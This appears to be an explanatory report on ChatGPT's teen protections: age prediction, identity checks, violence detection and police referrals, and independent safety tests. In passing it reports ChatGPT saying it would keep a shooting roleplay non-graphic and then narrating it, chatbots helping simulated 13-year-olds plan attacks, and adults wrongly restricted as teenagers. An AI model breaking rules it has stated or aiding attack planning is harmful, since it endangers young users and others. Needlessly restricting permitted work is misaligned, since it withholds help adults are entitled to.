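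The Verge's article *ChatGPT is using age prediction to restrict what minors see* dates the announcement of age prediction to December 2025, but OpenAI had described the feature three months earlier. The confusion may come from the under-18 principles, which OpenAI added to its Model Spec that December.

On 7 October 2026, IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026) treated an updated help page as the announcement of automatic age detection, but the rollout had begun earlier in the year. Emarat Al Youm's *كيف يعرف "شات جي بي تي" عمر المستخدم* (2026) reported this correctly a day later.

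### Where does it work differently?

The European Union has been the main exception. In January, OpenAI expected age prediction to reach the EU "in the coming weeks". It still wasn't available there in April, according to the notes from that month's meeting, and OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* promised only that it would come "soon". The current help page doesn't list the EU as an exception, so age prediction may have launched there since, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced a date.

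Where age prediction isn't running, a 15-year-old who claims to be 25 gets the same answers about weapons as an adult, unless another check detects the false age.

Age verification is stricter in Italy. Kicevski (2026), in *OpenAI will estimate ChatGPT users’ ages from their activity*, reported in February that Italian users had 60 days to complete it. Persona may ask them for both a selfie and an identity document. Age prediction had not reached the EU by April, so the Italian deadline probably did not depend on it. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *ChatGPT prepares to predict user age*, the European Commission and national regulators had been pressing for age checks for some time, and Italy already required them for major pornography sites.

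Australia differed mainly in timing. OpenAI expected ChatGPT for Teens to be fully available there on 8 September, three weeks after the worldwide launch, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

### Fewer missed teenagers, more misplaced adults

OpenAI can usually make age prediction miss fewer teenagers only by letting it misplace more adults, and the reverse is also true.

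A system of this kind typically gives each account a score for how likely its owner is to be under 18. The company then chooses a cut-off, and every account above it goes into the teen version. With a cut-off of 50%, the system would miss a teenager who writes like an adult and scores 40%. Lowering the cut-off to 30% would catch that teenager, but it would also put every adult who scores between 30% and 50% into the teen version.

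The table shows how this works for a service with 100 million users, of whom 10 million are under 18. All its numbers are invented.

| Cut-off | Teenagers missed | Adults misplaced | Total in the teen version | Adults' share of the teen version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25%, or 2.5 million | 2%, or 1.8 million | 9.3 million | 19% |
| Middle | 12%, or 1.2 million | 5%, or 4.5 million | 13.3 million | 34% |
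| Low | 6%, or 0.6 million | 12%, or 10.8 million | 20.2 million | 53% |

With the middle cut-off, the system correctly classifies 95% of adults, but a third of the people in the teen version are adults. Adults outnumber teenagers nine to one, so even 5% of adults is a large number of people. The low cut-off would put another 600,000 teenagers in the teen version, but also another 6.3 million adults, or more than ten for each extra teenager.

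OpenAI can avoid this trade-off only with better information. If its signals distinguished adults from teenagers more clearly, any given cut-off would misclassify fewer of both. Age verification also helps, because it moves the adults who complete it out of the teen version while keeping teenagers in.

### What is known about the real error rate?

The only error rate for ChatGPT comes from a leak. By mid-March 2026, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised that report and added that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Keegan gave the same 12% figure in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*.

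The leak concerned a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. Some people at OpenAI feared that minors would gain access to it, and the company postponed the launch indefinitely. ChatGPT now uses the same age estimate to help decide who gets the teen limits on weapons information.

If the system missed 12% of all 100 million minors, 12 million would get adult answers. The true number could be much lower, because teenagers who give their real age get the teen version regardless of the system's estimate. It is unclear from the summaries whether the 12% covers all minors or only those whose age the system estimated. The 12% figure is also at least eight months old, and OpenAI has since strengthened the system.

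There is no comparable figure for adults mistaken for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported some cases and called the system "a little overzealous". Complaints like these show that the error happens, but not how often. Public complaints will also make the system look more overcautious than it is, because misplaced adults have a reason to complain and teenagers who get the adult version generally don't.

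TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) describes a November 2025 evaluation by the Family Online Safety Institute, which used a simulated teenager's account and found weaknesses in how OpenAI established age. The evaluation is of little help in judging age prediction, which reached users two months later.

The invented example resembles ChatGPT in one respect, the share of users who are minors. OpenAI told the April meeting that it had around 900 million weekly users, so 100 million minors would be about 11% of them, close to the 10% in the table. Because adults far outnumber minors, even a low error rate among adults would put a great many of them in the teen version.

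### What the errors mean for the two rules

The teen weapons limits depend on the estimate, so with the middle cut-off in the example, they would miss 1.2 million teenagers and apply to 4.5 million adults until they verified their age.

The missed teenagers would still have the same protection as adults, including more cautious answers after warning signs.

The system is more likely to miss some teenagers than others. To reach the adult version, a teenager usually has to give a false age and then behave enough like an adult to pass. IT Brief UK reported that experts expect sophisticated users to find ways to hide behaviour that reveals their age. A 16-year-old who wants information about weapons badly enough could stop asking about homework, or borrow an older brother's account. The few teenagers who most worry OpenAI may therefore be more likely than average to escape the limits, although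 there is no public data on this.

Some adults are probably more likely than others to be mistaken for teenagers. University students, teachers preparing lessons and parents who help with schoolwork have habits that could resemble a teenager's. A teacher who asks how a school's door alarm works might get a restricted answer because the rest of her chats are about algebra.

Errors in estimating age don't affect the mass-attack limits because they apply to users of all ages. The drawback is that the limits restrict every adult, including the great majority whose age OpenAI had estimated correctly.

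### Is it acceptable to profile everyone?

OpenAI has to examine adults' habits as well as teenagers' to tell which users are teenagers. Age prediction uses what people talk about and when they are online, and many never expected ChatGPT to use their conversations to guess their age. Altman (2025) himself wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that AI accounts may be among the most personally sensitive people will ever have, and that conversations with AI deserve protection like that for talks with a doctor or lawyer.

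OpenAI is drawing a new conclusion about each person, even if it already holds the conversations and collects nothing new. It can answer that the system looks only at "general topics", but those can include illness or divorce.

The way to stop the estimates is to verify with Persona, if the account is eligible. This is also intrusive, because a user who dislikes having their behaviour analysed must show a company their face or passport instead. Users can also email OpenAI to object to its use of their data for age prediction, though the help page doesn't promise that an objection will end it.

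### What happens to the selfie and the passport?

Persona receives the selfie or identity document that the user uploads. A document must show the user's full name, date of birth and photograph, but the user may cover the document number. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of the check. OpenAI receives neither, and stores only the date of birth or estimated age that Persona passes on.

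Critics quoted by IT Brief UK worry about outside companies storing identity documents, and point to earlier breaches at other technology firms. Deleting documents after a week greatly reduces the number a thief could steal at once, but documents could still be stolen during that week, and users have to trust that the deletion happens.

Altman defended identity checks as "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff". His case is stronger when few adults have to make it. If OpenAI verified everyone, all 90 million adults in the invented example would have to show a face or a document. With age prediction and the middle cut-off, only the 4.5 million adults wrongly classified as teenagers would have a reason to do so. The other 85.5 million would avoid the identity check, but OpenAI would still analyse their behaviour.

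Adults wrongly placed in the teen version can refuse both the selfie and the document and stay there. That would matter little to someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for recipes, but a locksmith who relies on it at work would have much more reason to provide one, so in practice the choice is freer for some adults than for others.

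## How does OpenAI detect signs of violence, and what does it then do?

OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations with automated systems, and trained staff read the ones those systems flag. The staff can dismiss a case, ban the account or send the case for a deeper investigation. If OpenAI then finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it refers the case to law enforcement. It made more than 200 of these referrals between July and September 2026, but has not said how many were false alarms.

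### From a flag to a decision

Suppose a man spends several evenings telling ChatGPT about a former business partner he believes cheated him. One night he writes that the partner will regret it, and asks how to find out when the partner is alone in his office.

Automated systems analyse what the man types and how he behaves. OpenAI listed several kinds in its April post on community safety. Classifiers sort text into categories, such as threatening and harmless. Reasoning models work through a passage in steps before judging it, so they can probably use context better. OpenAI also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Those two would be little help here, because the man has uploaded nothing and used only ordinary words.

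If the systems flag the conversation, a reviewer reads it along with the surrounding messages and looks for patterns over time. OpenAI includes this step because software can detect an alarming phrase but miss why someone wrote it, for example if the partner is a character in a screenplay.

The reviewer may dismiss the case or give it a low priority. If the man has broken the rules on violence, OpenAI bans his account, and it may also ban his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the overall risk "using structured criteria". That presumably means they ask the same questions about every case, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

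Most bans, even for violence, don't lead to a referral, so the man could lose his account without the partner or the police hearing about it. OpenAI also does not appear to have said how long the process takes, which would matter a great deal if he had mentioned a date.

OpenAI handles threats of suicide differently. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reported in 2025 that ChatGPT directs suicidal users to professional help and that OpenAI does not contact the police about them.

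### What makes a risk "imminent and credible"?

OpenAI has not published a definition of "imminent" or "credible". In ordinary use, a risk is imminent if the violence could happen soon, and credible if there is good reason to think the person might carry it out.

The company has kept this standard but now accepts less explicit evidence. The more flexible criteria that O'Leary described in February allow for users who never discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. For example, someone might describe a grudge against a colleague and mention a new gun without saying when he plans to use it. The missing date could have counted heavily against a referral under the older approach, but investigators can now infer the danger from the rest of what he wrote.

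O'Leary's wording also suggests a change in what investigators look for. In 2025 they looked for "credible and imminent planning" in the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, but she described the current test as "imminent and credible risk", which could cover a dangerous person who hasn't typed out a plan. One changed word in a letter is weak evidence, but it fits her statement that OpenAI would refer the same account today.

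In that case the software flagged the account, but reviewers decided against a referral. More sensitive software would not have led to a report unless the reviewers had also applied a different test. Sensitivity still matters for conversations that would otherwise never reach a reviewer.

Flexible criteria are harder to apply consistently. Two investigators can easily agree on whether a message names a victim, but they may disagree about whether a bitter, rambling conversation suggests that someone is about to be violent. OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, which should help, but any test that catches more people who describe their plans only vaguely will also flag more people who have no plan.

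### Signs spread over several chats

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT on Monday that her neighbour has ruined her life and deserves to suffer. On Thursday, in a new chat, she asks which household products are the most poisonous. Parents ask the same question to make a kitchen safe for a toddler, so Thursday's chat alone gives no reason for concern.

Connecting the two chats is difficult because the system has to select what to save on Monday, before her later question shows what is relevant. It also has to judge whether the connection means anything, since many people complain about a neighbour and buy drain cleaner in the same week. It has to keep enough information to detect a pattern, but not so much that an old outburst counts against someone permanently.

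Gizmodo reported in 2025 that OpenAI had acknowledged its model's safety performance could get worse during longer conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes the company's solution. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier chats that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. It might then try to calm the user, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account, but the post doesn't give the period. It also doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct a note.

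OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble dangerous ones and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. In cases about harming others, that rate improved by 16% within single long conversations. Across several conversations, it improved by 52% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If 52% is a relative improvement, the share of safe responses might have risen from 50% to 76%, or from 20% to about 30%. In the second case, ChatGPT would still fail most of the time.

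The tests also provide little evidence about whether ChatGPT overreacts. OpenAI found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the notes, which is reassuring for most users. But everyday chats rarely involve violence, so the finding doesn't show how ChatGPT treats a crime writer or someone with a dark sense of humour.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is more worrying, because a note that recorded a line from someone's short story as a real threat could make innocent questions look sinister in later chats.

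### Measures that don't wait for a reviewer

The more cautious answers that OpenAI announced in October seem to build on this work. Like the automatic ending of chats, they apparently take effect without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversation first.

| Action | Trigger | Does a person check first? |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious answers | Warning signs in recent chats | Apparently not |
| Ended chat | Signs of fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone | No |
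| Account pause | Several ended chats | OpenAI has not said |
| Account ban | A breach of the rules on violence | Yes, after an automated flag |
| Law enforcement referral | An imminent and credible risk to others | Yes, after a deeper investigation |

The lack of a human check matters because dangerous users are rare. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 of them were fixated on violence, and that the system caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging only one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would end the chats of 9,000 people who were fixated on violence and about 120,000 who were not. More than nine in ten of the people affected would have been wrongly flagged, even though the system was right about 99.99% of ordinary users.

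Ending a chat by mistake does little harm, because the user can presumably start another. A pause is more serious for someone who relies on ChatGPT at work. OpenAI hasn't said how many ended chats lead to a pause or how long a pause lasts. In April it promised to review appeals against its enforcement decisions, but it hadn't yet announced pauses, so it is unclear whether users can appeal against them.

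OpenAI was more precise about a different danger two weeks later, on 16 November, when it announced warnings for people who try to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

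OpenAI estimated that its new tool for detecting abusive images would flag 48% fewer images than the existing one while finding about as many abusive ones. It also reported that reviewers at one company that tried the tool confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags.

Comparable figures for violence would be harder to produce, because a reviewer can usually see that an image shows abuse but can't confirm from what a man wrote that he will attack his business partner. OpenAI could still publish how often its reviewers agree with the automated flags and how many bans it reverses on appeal.

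### What the referral figure leaves out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in three months, or a little over two a day. It did not give their outcomes or earlier totals. Rijo found that it also had not named the countries or agencies that received the referrals, or said how many concerned threats to particular people. Nor did OpenAI report the number of false alarms, so readers can't tell how many innocent people the police visited.

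OpenAI's regular statistics don't fill these gaps. Its *Trust & transparency* page has no count of reports about violence. For January to June 2026, the page lists 28 emergency requests that governments made to OpenAI for user data, and 126,597 reports about child exploitation that OpenAI made to an American clearing house.

Two hundred referrals among 1.2 billion weekly users is roughly one for every six million people. The ratio shows that referrals are rare, which is some comfort to anyone who worries that OpenAI reports every angry message, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The same ratio could come from an excellent system that referred 200 of 220 users planning violence and nobody else, or from a terrible one that referred 20 of 2,000 such users along with 180 harmless people.

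To judge accuracy, outsiders would need to know how many of the people referred were dangerous and how many dangerous people OpenAI missed. The second number is especially hard to find, because a missed user usually becomes known only after an attack.

OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news reports about two cases. Neither case seems to be from the quarter OpenAI was describing.

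### The farmer in Brazil

*Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026), a BBC News Brasil report, is about a 36-year-old man in the state of Espírito Santo. Police believe his conversations with ChatGPT over about two months pointed to a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself.

OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. The state police received it three days before arresting the man, a farmer, on 19 June, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian reprint of a later BBC report. The police acted quickly because the early information suggested he meant to kill the boy by 20 June. OpenAI must therefore have made this referral before the third quarter began.

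The man denies that he intended to harm his son. His lawyer told the BBC that his client had only been talking nonsense to a chatbot, and that if this were a crime, everyone would have to go to prison. The man spent 54 days in custody. When the BBC reported on the case in September, he had not been charged, but he had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son and the boy's mother.

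Brenno Andrade, who leads the state's cybercrime police, said officers had confirmed everything OpenAI reported, but the evidence the BBC describes is less conclusive. Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose, which they saw as a possible sign of suicidal intent. They were still examining the man's phone to find out whether he had really approached a hired killer, as he had allegedly told ChatGPT. Whether he did could decide the case, because in Brazilian law an act generally becomes a crime only once someone begins to carry it out.

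Andrade said OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, argued that the whole exchange is necessary because it might show whether the chatbot steered the conversation. Rijo, citing a Kyrgyz news site's summary of the BBC's reporting, attributed this complaint to the man's own lawyer, but the fuller text from InternetUA attributes it to Fernandes, who does not appear to represent him.

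She has a strong point. A violent message means something different if ChatGPT had just asked the man to describe his worst thoughts, or had agreed to help with a story. OpenAI wouldn't tell the BBC why it had left out ChatGPT's replies. Privacy can hardly be the reason, since the man's own messages are more private than the replies.

### The threats in Florida

In the second, more clear-cut case, a 25-year-old former bank analyst told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, which drew on the Palm Beach Post, reported that he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes repeated, detailed threats of murder and sexual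 assault that extended to her family.

The BBC report dates OpenAI's warning to the FBI to August, but that is probably when the story became public. The OECD entry is from 15 August and already refers to legal action against him, so OpenAI likely made this referral before July as well.

A sentence for threats or stalking shows that the authorities were right to take the man seriously, but not that he would have killed her. The OECD concludes only that the report "plausibly prevented harm", which seems fair.

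Both men had apparently identified a victim and a deadline. OpenAI might well have reported them under the stricter criteria too, so neither case shows what the looser criteria achieve. A case in which the user never mentioned a date but turned out to have a weapon and a target would be a better test, but OpenAI hasn't described one.

### Private speech, fiction and people in crisis

Critics of this system can object to the scanning as well as the referrals. OpenAI has to analyse a vast number of innocent conversations to find a few dangerous ones, and many people tell ChatGPT things they would tell nobody else. Berrien wrote in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* that the man in Florida thought he was venting in private. Few people will sympathise with him, but someone who is frightened by his own violent thoughts, and would never act on them, might also stop writing about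 them if he expects a stranger to read them. He would then lose any chance of ChatGPT persuading him to see a doctor.

Fiction and jokes can look like threats. Fernandes said investigators need ways to tell a real threat from an emotional outburst, a fantasy or a deliberate provocation, and warned against routine investigations based only on an AI's interpretation of someone's words. OpenAI's human review is meant to prevent that. It should work well when a novelist has discussed her plot for weeks, but less well when someone writes a single violent paragraph with no explanation.

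In September 2025 a 13-year-old at a Florida school asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend in class. He reportedly said afterwards that it was a joke about a classmate who had been annoying him. OpenAI did not report him. The school's monitoring software, Gaggle, flagged the question, and the school brought in the police, who arrested him, according to Geekflare's *Florida Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT About Killing His Friend*. The school had good reason to check, since it couldn't know whether he was joking, but a conversation with his parents might have been enough.

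The risks are greater for people in a mental health crisis. Platformer reported OpenAI's October 2025 estimates that, in a given week, 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users (560,000 people) show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% (1.2 million) express suicidal intent. OpenAI's policy of not reporting suicidal users to the police protects many of them, but not someone who also talks about hurting others, as the Brazilian farmer allegedly did. Armed officers who arrive expecting a killer may frighten a confused or suicidal person into doing something dangerous. OpenAI hasn't said whether it ever asks the police to bring a mental health worker.

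### The case for reporting more

Banning an account doesn't protect the person under threat. The user keeps any weapon he has, the intended victim doesn't know to be careful, and OpenAI may lose its only view of what he is planning. The police can find out what OpenAI can't, such as whether he owns a gun or has a history of violence. A report to them can therefore be worthwhile even when OpenAI is unsure, provided they treat it as a reason to make enquiries and not as proof.

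Patricia Peck, a Brazilian specialist in digital law, told the BBC that companies have an ethical and sometimes legal duty to act when there is a specific victim, the means to carry out the threat and an immediate risk. Therapists in many American states have a similar duty when a patient threatens an identifiable person, although they generally know the patient far better than OpenAI knows a user. Peck also warned against excessive surveillance and said companies should intervene only when the risk justifies it.

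Her test is stricter than OpenAI's current one in one respect, because she expects a known victim and available means. It would support reporting both the farmer and the man in Florida. It gives less support to reporting someone whose messages are violent but vague, and OpenAI's looser criteria make the most difference in such cases.

Reporting many more of those vague cases could also slow the police's response to urgent ones. In the invented example above, the automated system wrongly flagged 120,000 people in a week. If OpenAI passed on even one in a hundred of them, the police would get 1,200 false alarms a week, compared with the total of about 15 referrals a week that OpenAI made in the third quarter.

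## Do the protections work, and how will anyone know?

Independent testers found that ChatGPT usually refused to help teenagers harm themselves, but often didn't direct them to sources of help or alert their parents. The tests described here all predate the October limits, so they are evidence about OpenAI's record, not the new rules. OpenAI has promised to publish its own evidence in the Community Safety Report, but has not committed to including the figures that outsiders would need most.

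### The same questions, before and after

The most detailed test led Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute to rate ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" on 7 October. The institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts from 13 July to 17 August, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, and again from 25 August to 28 September. It could therefore put the same prompts to the same kinds of account and see what had changed. It used more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each round.

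The mental health part was the most carefully designed. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists read 390 prompts and decided that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered. Because the psychiatrists set the standard in advance, nobody could adjust it after seeing the answers. The table covers those 201 prompts.

| What ChatGPT's answer did | Before the launch | After the launch |
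|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The much-quoted finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals comes from the third row. ChatGPT had missed nearly as many before the launch, and the three-point fall amounts to only about six prompts, so it could easily be due to chance.

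The drop in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss because it was so steep on some subjects. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for questions about depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but it rose from 4% to 58% for drugs and alcohol.

Clinicians who reviewed the answers thought much of the content was sound, and sometimes better than in the summer. But after the launch, ChatGPT asked a question in only 13% of its answers to crisis prompts. Before the launch, it had done so in nearly every answer, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger.

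### What held up and what didn't

ChatGPT refused all the explicitly romantic and sexual roleplay that testers requested. It also generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting.

ChatGPT was less consistent about violent roleplay. In one test, it said it would keep a scene about a shooting non-graphic and then narrated it, although OpenAI's under-18 principles rule out even non-graphic violent roleplay. This is probably the result most relevant to the October limits, because ChatGPT stated a version of a clear rule and then broke the rule anyway.

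Other changes had little effect. The institute used 168 prompts to test whether ChatGPT still talked to teenagers like a friend, and most of the answers were much the same as before. When Study Mode was off, ChatGPT usually displayed a reminder about it but still completed the homework in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. Testers saw two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts.

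Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Harrison Dupré (2026) that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one, and that parents would have no way of noticing (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

A chatbot can refuse nearly every dangerous request and still get the worst overall rating, because the institute weighs how bad each failure would be as well as how likely it is, rather than averaging these results. It expects ChatGPT to recognise at least 95% of the cases that need a crisis resource. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five most severe harms: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis or mania.

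Violence against other people isn't one of the five. The institute did not try to measure whether ChatGPT would help a teenager plan an attack, so the rating is very little evidence of whether it would, even for the period before October.

### Why did the parents' alerts not arrive?

The most disputed result is that no alerts arrived when testers posed as teenagers in crisis. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and held conversations lasting from a few minutes to an hour. Every conversation included an explicit disclosure about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

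The institute got four alerts in its main round of testing, all on accounts that had been used for weeks to discuss such subjects. It concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious any one message is.

OpenAI gave the institute a simpler explanation, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It has since added this to a help page. The company said that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

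The institute then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group. That number matters a great deal, because only accounts that had been linked for long enough and still produced no alert are evidence against OpenAI's explanation. The four alerts fit either explanation, since an account with weeks of history has also been linked for weeks. Repeating the test on accounts linked for a full day would do much to settle the question.

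Even if OpenAI is right, a mother who links her account because she is worried about her son gets no alerts for the first few hours. Until recently, OpenAI didn't mention this delay on its help page.

The alerts that do arrive seem to be coming sooner. In November 2025, Common Sense Media waited between 24 and more than 48 hours for a warning, when one came at all. The two alerts it received in the summer of 2026 came three hours and three days after the first serious message, and the two after the launch came within an hour. Those four alerts are too few to establish a trend.

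### OpenAI's other replies

Testers also used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to see whether age prediction would move the accounts into the teen version. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, they wrote about middle school and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but age prediction did not move any of the accounts.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. The institute had therefore stopped halfway through that period. But this also means a 13-year-old who gives a false age may spend two weeks outside ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI says such users get some added protection in the meantime, weaker than the teen version's. It is unclear whether that protection includes the teen limits on weapons information.

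OpenAI said its own larger-scale data showed an increase in the crisis hotline information displayed to under-18s over the same period. That could be true without contradicting the institute, because ChatGPT may show hotlines more often to people who don't need them. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the psychiatrists had judged that none of the 30 called for one.

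The institute acknowledges limits to its study. It ran one round of tests after the other, so a change in the underlying model could have caused some of the differences between them. It tested only accounts in the San Francisco area and did not test voice conversations. It also did not calculate how consistently its testers scored the answers.

Common Sense Media also takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. If anything, OpenAI's funding would give it a reason to judge the company leniently.

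### A test with violent intent

Another study is much more relevant to the October limits. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings.

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that eight of the ten chatbots tested were willing to help. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, so ChatGPT was among the eight. Claude was the only one that also reliably discouraged the supposed attacker. The study, published on 11 March 2026, analysed more than 700 responses from accounts in the United States and Ireland, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in virtually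 every exchange.

The scenarios reflected real kinds of attack in the United States and the European Union, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Gizmodo found the results alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. If the 700 responses were spread evenly, each chatbot gave about 70. That is enough to distinguish a chatbot that nearly always helps from one that mostly refuses, but not to rank two that behave similarly.

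The larger problem is that CCDH ran its tests before OpenAI introduced age prediction or ChatGPT for Teens. The results support the view that ChatGPT needed stricter rules for teenagers who show an interest in violence, but they can't show how it treats those teenagers a year later. The institute's study is recent, but it is mostly about something else.

### What the experts asked for

Many of the doubts about ChatGPT for Teens date from its launch, when the experts quoted in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* all wanted extensive independent testing before anyone recommended it to families.

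Josh Golin, who leads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, objected that the product had "no accountability mechanism". OpenAI had said that full-time employees review all flagged content before it notifies a parent, and that it aims to do so within an hour. Golin doubted that the company employed enough people for this. He asked how many chats it flags each day, how many reviewers it has and how long they spend on each case.

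He also wanted OpenAI to test alerts on a small group first to find out whether they left teenagers better off. Even an accurate alert can do harm, for instance if a parent reacts with rage. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supported alerts about eating disorders because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on the family. She accepted, though, that some parents make the problem worse.

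Golin also complained that most parents never use tools of this kind. He preferred protections that apply by default. The teen weapons limits do, at least for teenagers whom ChatGPT recognises as teenagers.

Torney was also among these experts, so his criticism and the October assessment come from the same organisation and shouldn't count as independent. On launch day, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed figures they wanted from OpenAI: how often the system fails to send an alert when it should, how long alerts take, how many families have linked accounts, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who gave a false age or aren't logged in.

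### What OpenAI has promised to publish

The first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, with no month given, and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI says the report will explain how the company trains its systems to detect and respond to violence and other harms, and how effective its safeguards are. Rijo reported that it will also include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data to support these findings".

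OpenAI promised to share "meaningful findings" but did not say which data it would include, so the company can decide which findings count as meaningful. It did not commit to publishing the numbers of referrals by country, banned accounts, and chats ended by ChatGPT, or the error rates of age prediction.

Because OpenAI announced the new limits only at the end of October, the first edition will cover at least four months without them and at most two with them. Half-yearly totals would mix the two periods. Monthly figures would be much more useful, because readers could compare September with December. The second edition will be the first to cover six full months under the new rules, and on OpenAI's schedule it should appear in the second half of 2027.

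A single total can also mislead. If referrals rose from 200 a quarter to 400, more users might have become dangerous, OpenAI might have become better at finding them, or its staff might have loosened their criteria. Readers could begin to tell these explanations apart only if OpenAI also published how many cases its reviewers examined and what happened after the referrals.

### What would count as evidence?

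To show that the limits reduce harm, OpenAI would need separate evidence that ChatGPT follows them, that they apply to the right people, and that those people behave differently as a result.

| Measurement | What it would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of restricted questions on which ChatGPT withholds the detail | Whether ChatGPT follows the limits | Real users phrase things in ways testers don't expect |
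| Share of permitted questions that ChatGPT wrongly refuses | What the limits cost pupils, historians and others | OpenAI has not defined the boundary precisely |
| Age prediction errors in both directions | Whether the teen weapons limits reach teenagers | OpenAI knows the true age of relatively few users |
| Share of flagged chats that reviewers confirm, and of dangerous chats that the system misses | How accurately OpenAI detects violence | Missed chats are rare and hard to find |
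| What the police found after each referral | Whether OpenAI reports dangerous people | The police may not tell OpenAI |
| Later warning signs among users with and without the limits | Whether the limits change behaviour | It requires a comparison group |

Outsiders could measure the first two with test accounts, as the institute and CCDH did, but they would need to ask many questions. If testers asked 300 questions about weapons and ChatGPT never gave away a restricted detail, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by a standard rule of statistics. At that rate, if teenagers asked a hypothetical million such questions a month, there would be 10,000 failures a month.

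Only OpenAI can count what its detection system misses. Suppose one chat in 100,000 showed serious planning that the system had overlooked. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged chats at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none. They would be more likely to find some by reading chats that the system had nearly flagged, but they would still miss any that it had scored as harmless. Every extra chat they read also intrudes on someone's privacy.

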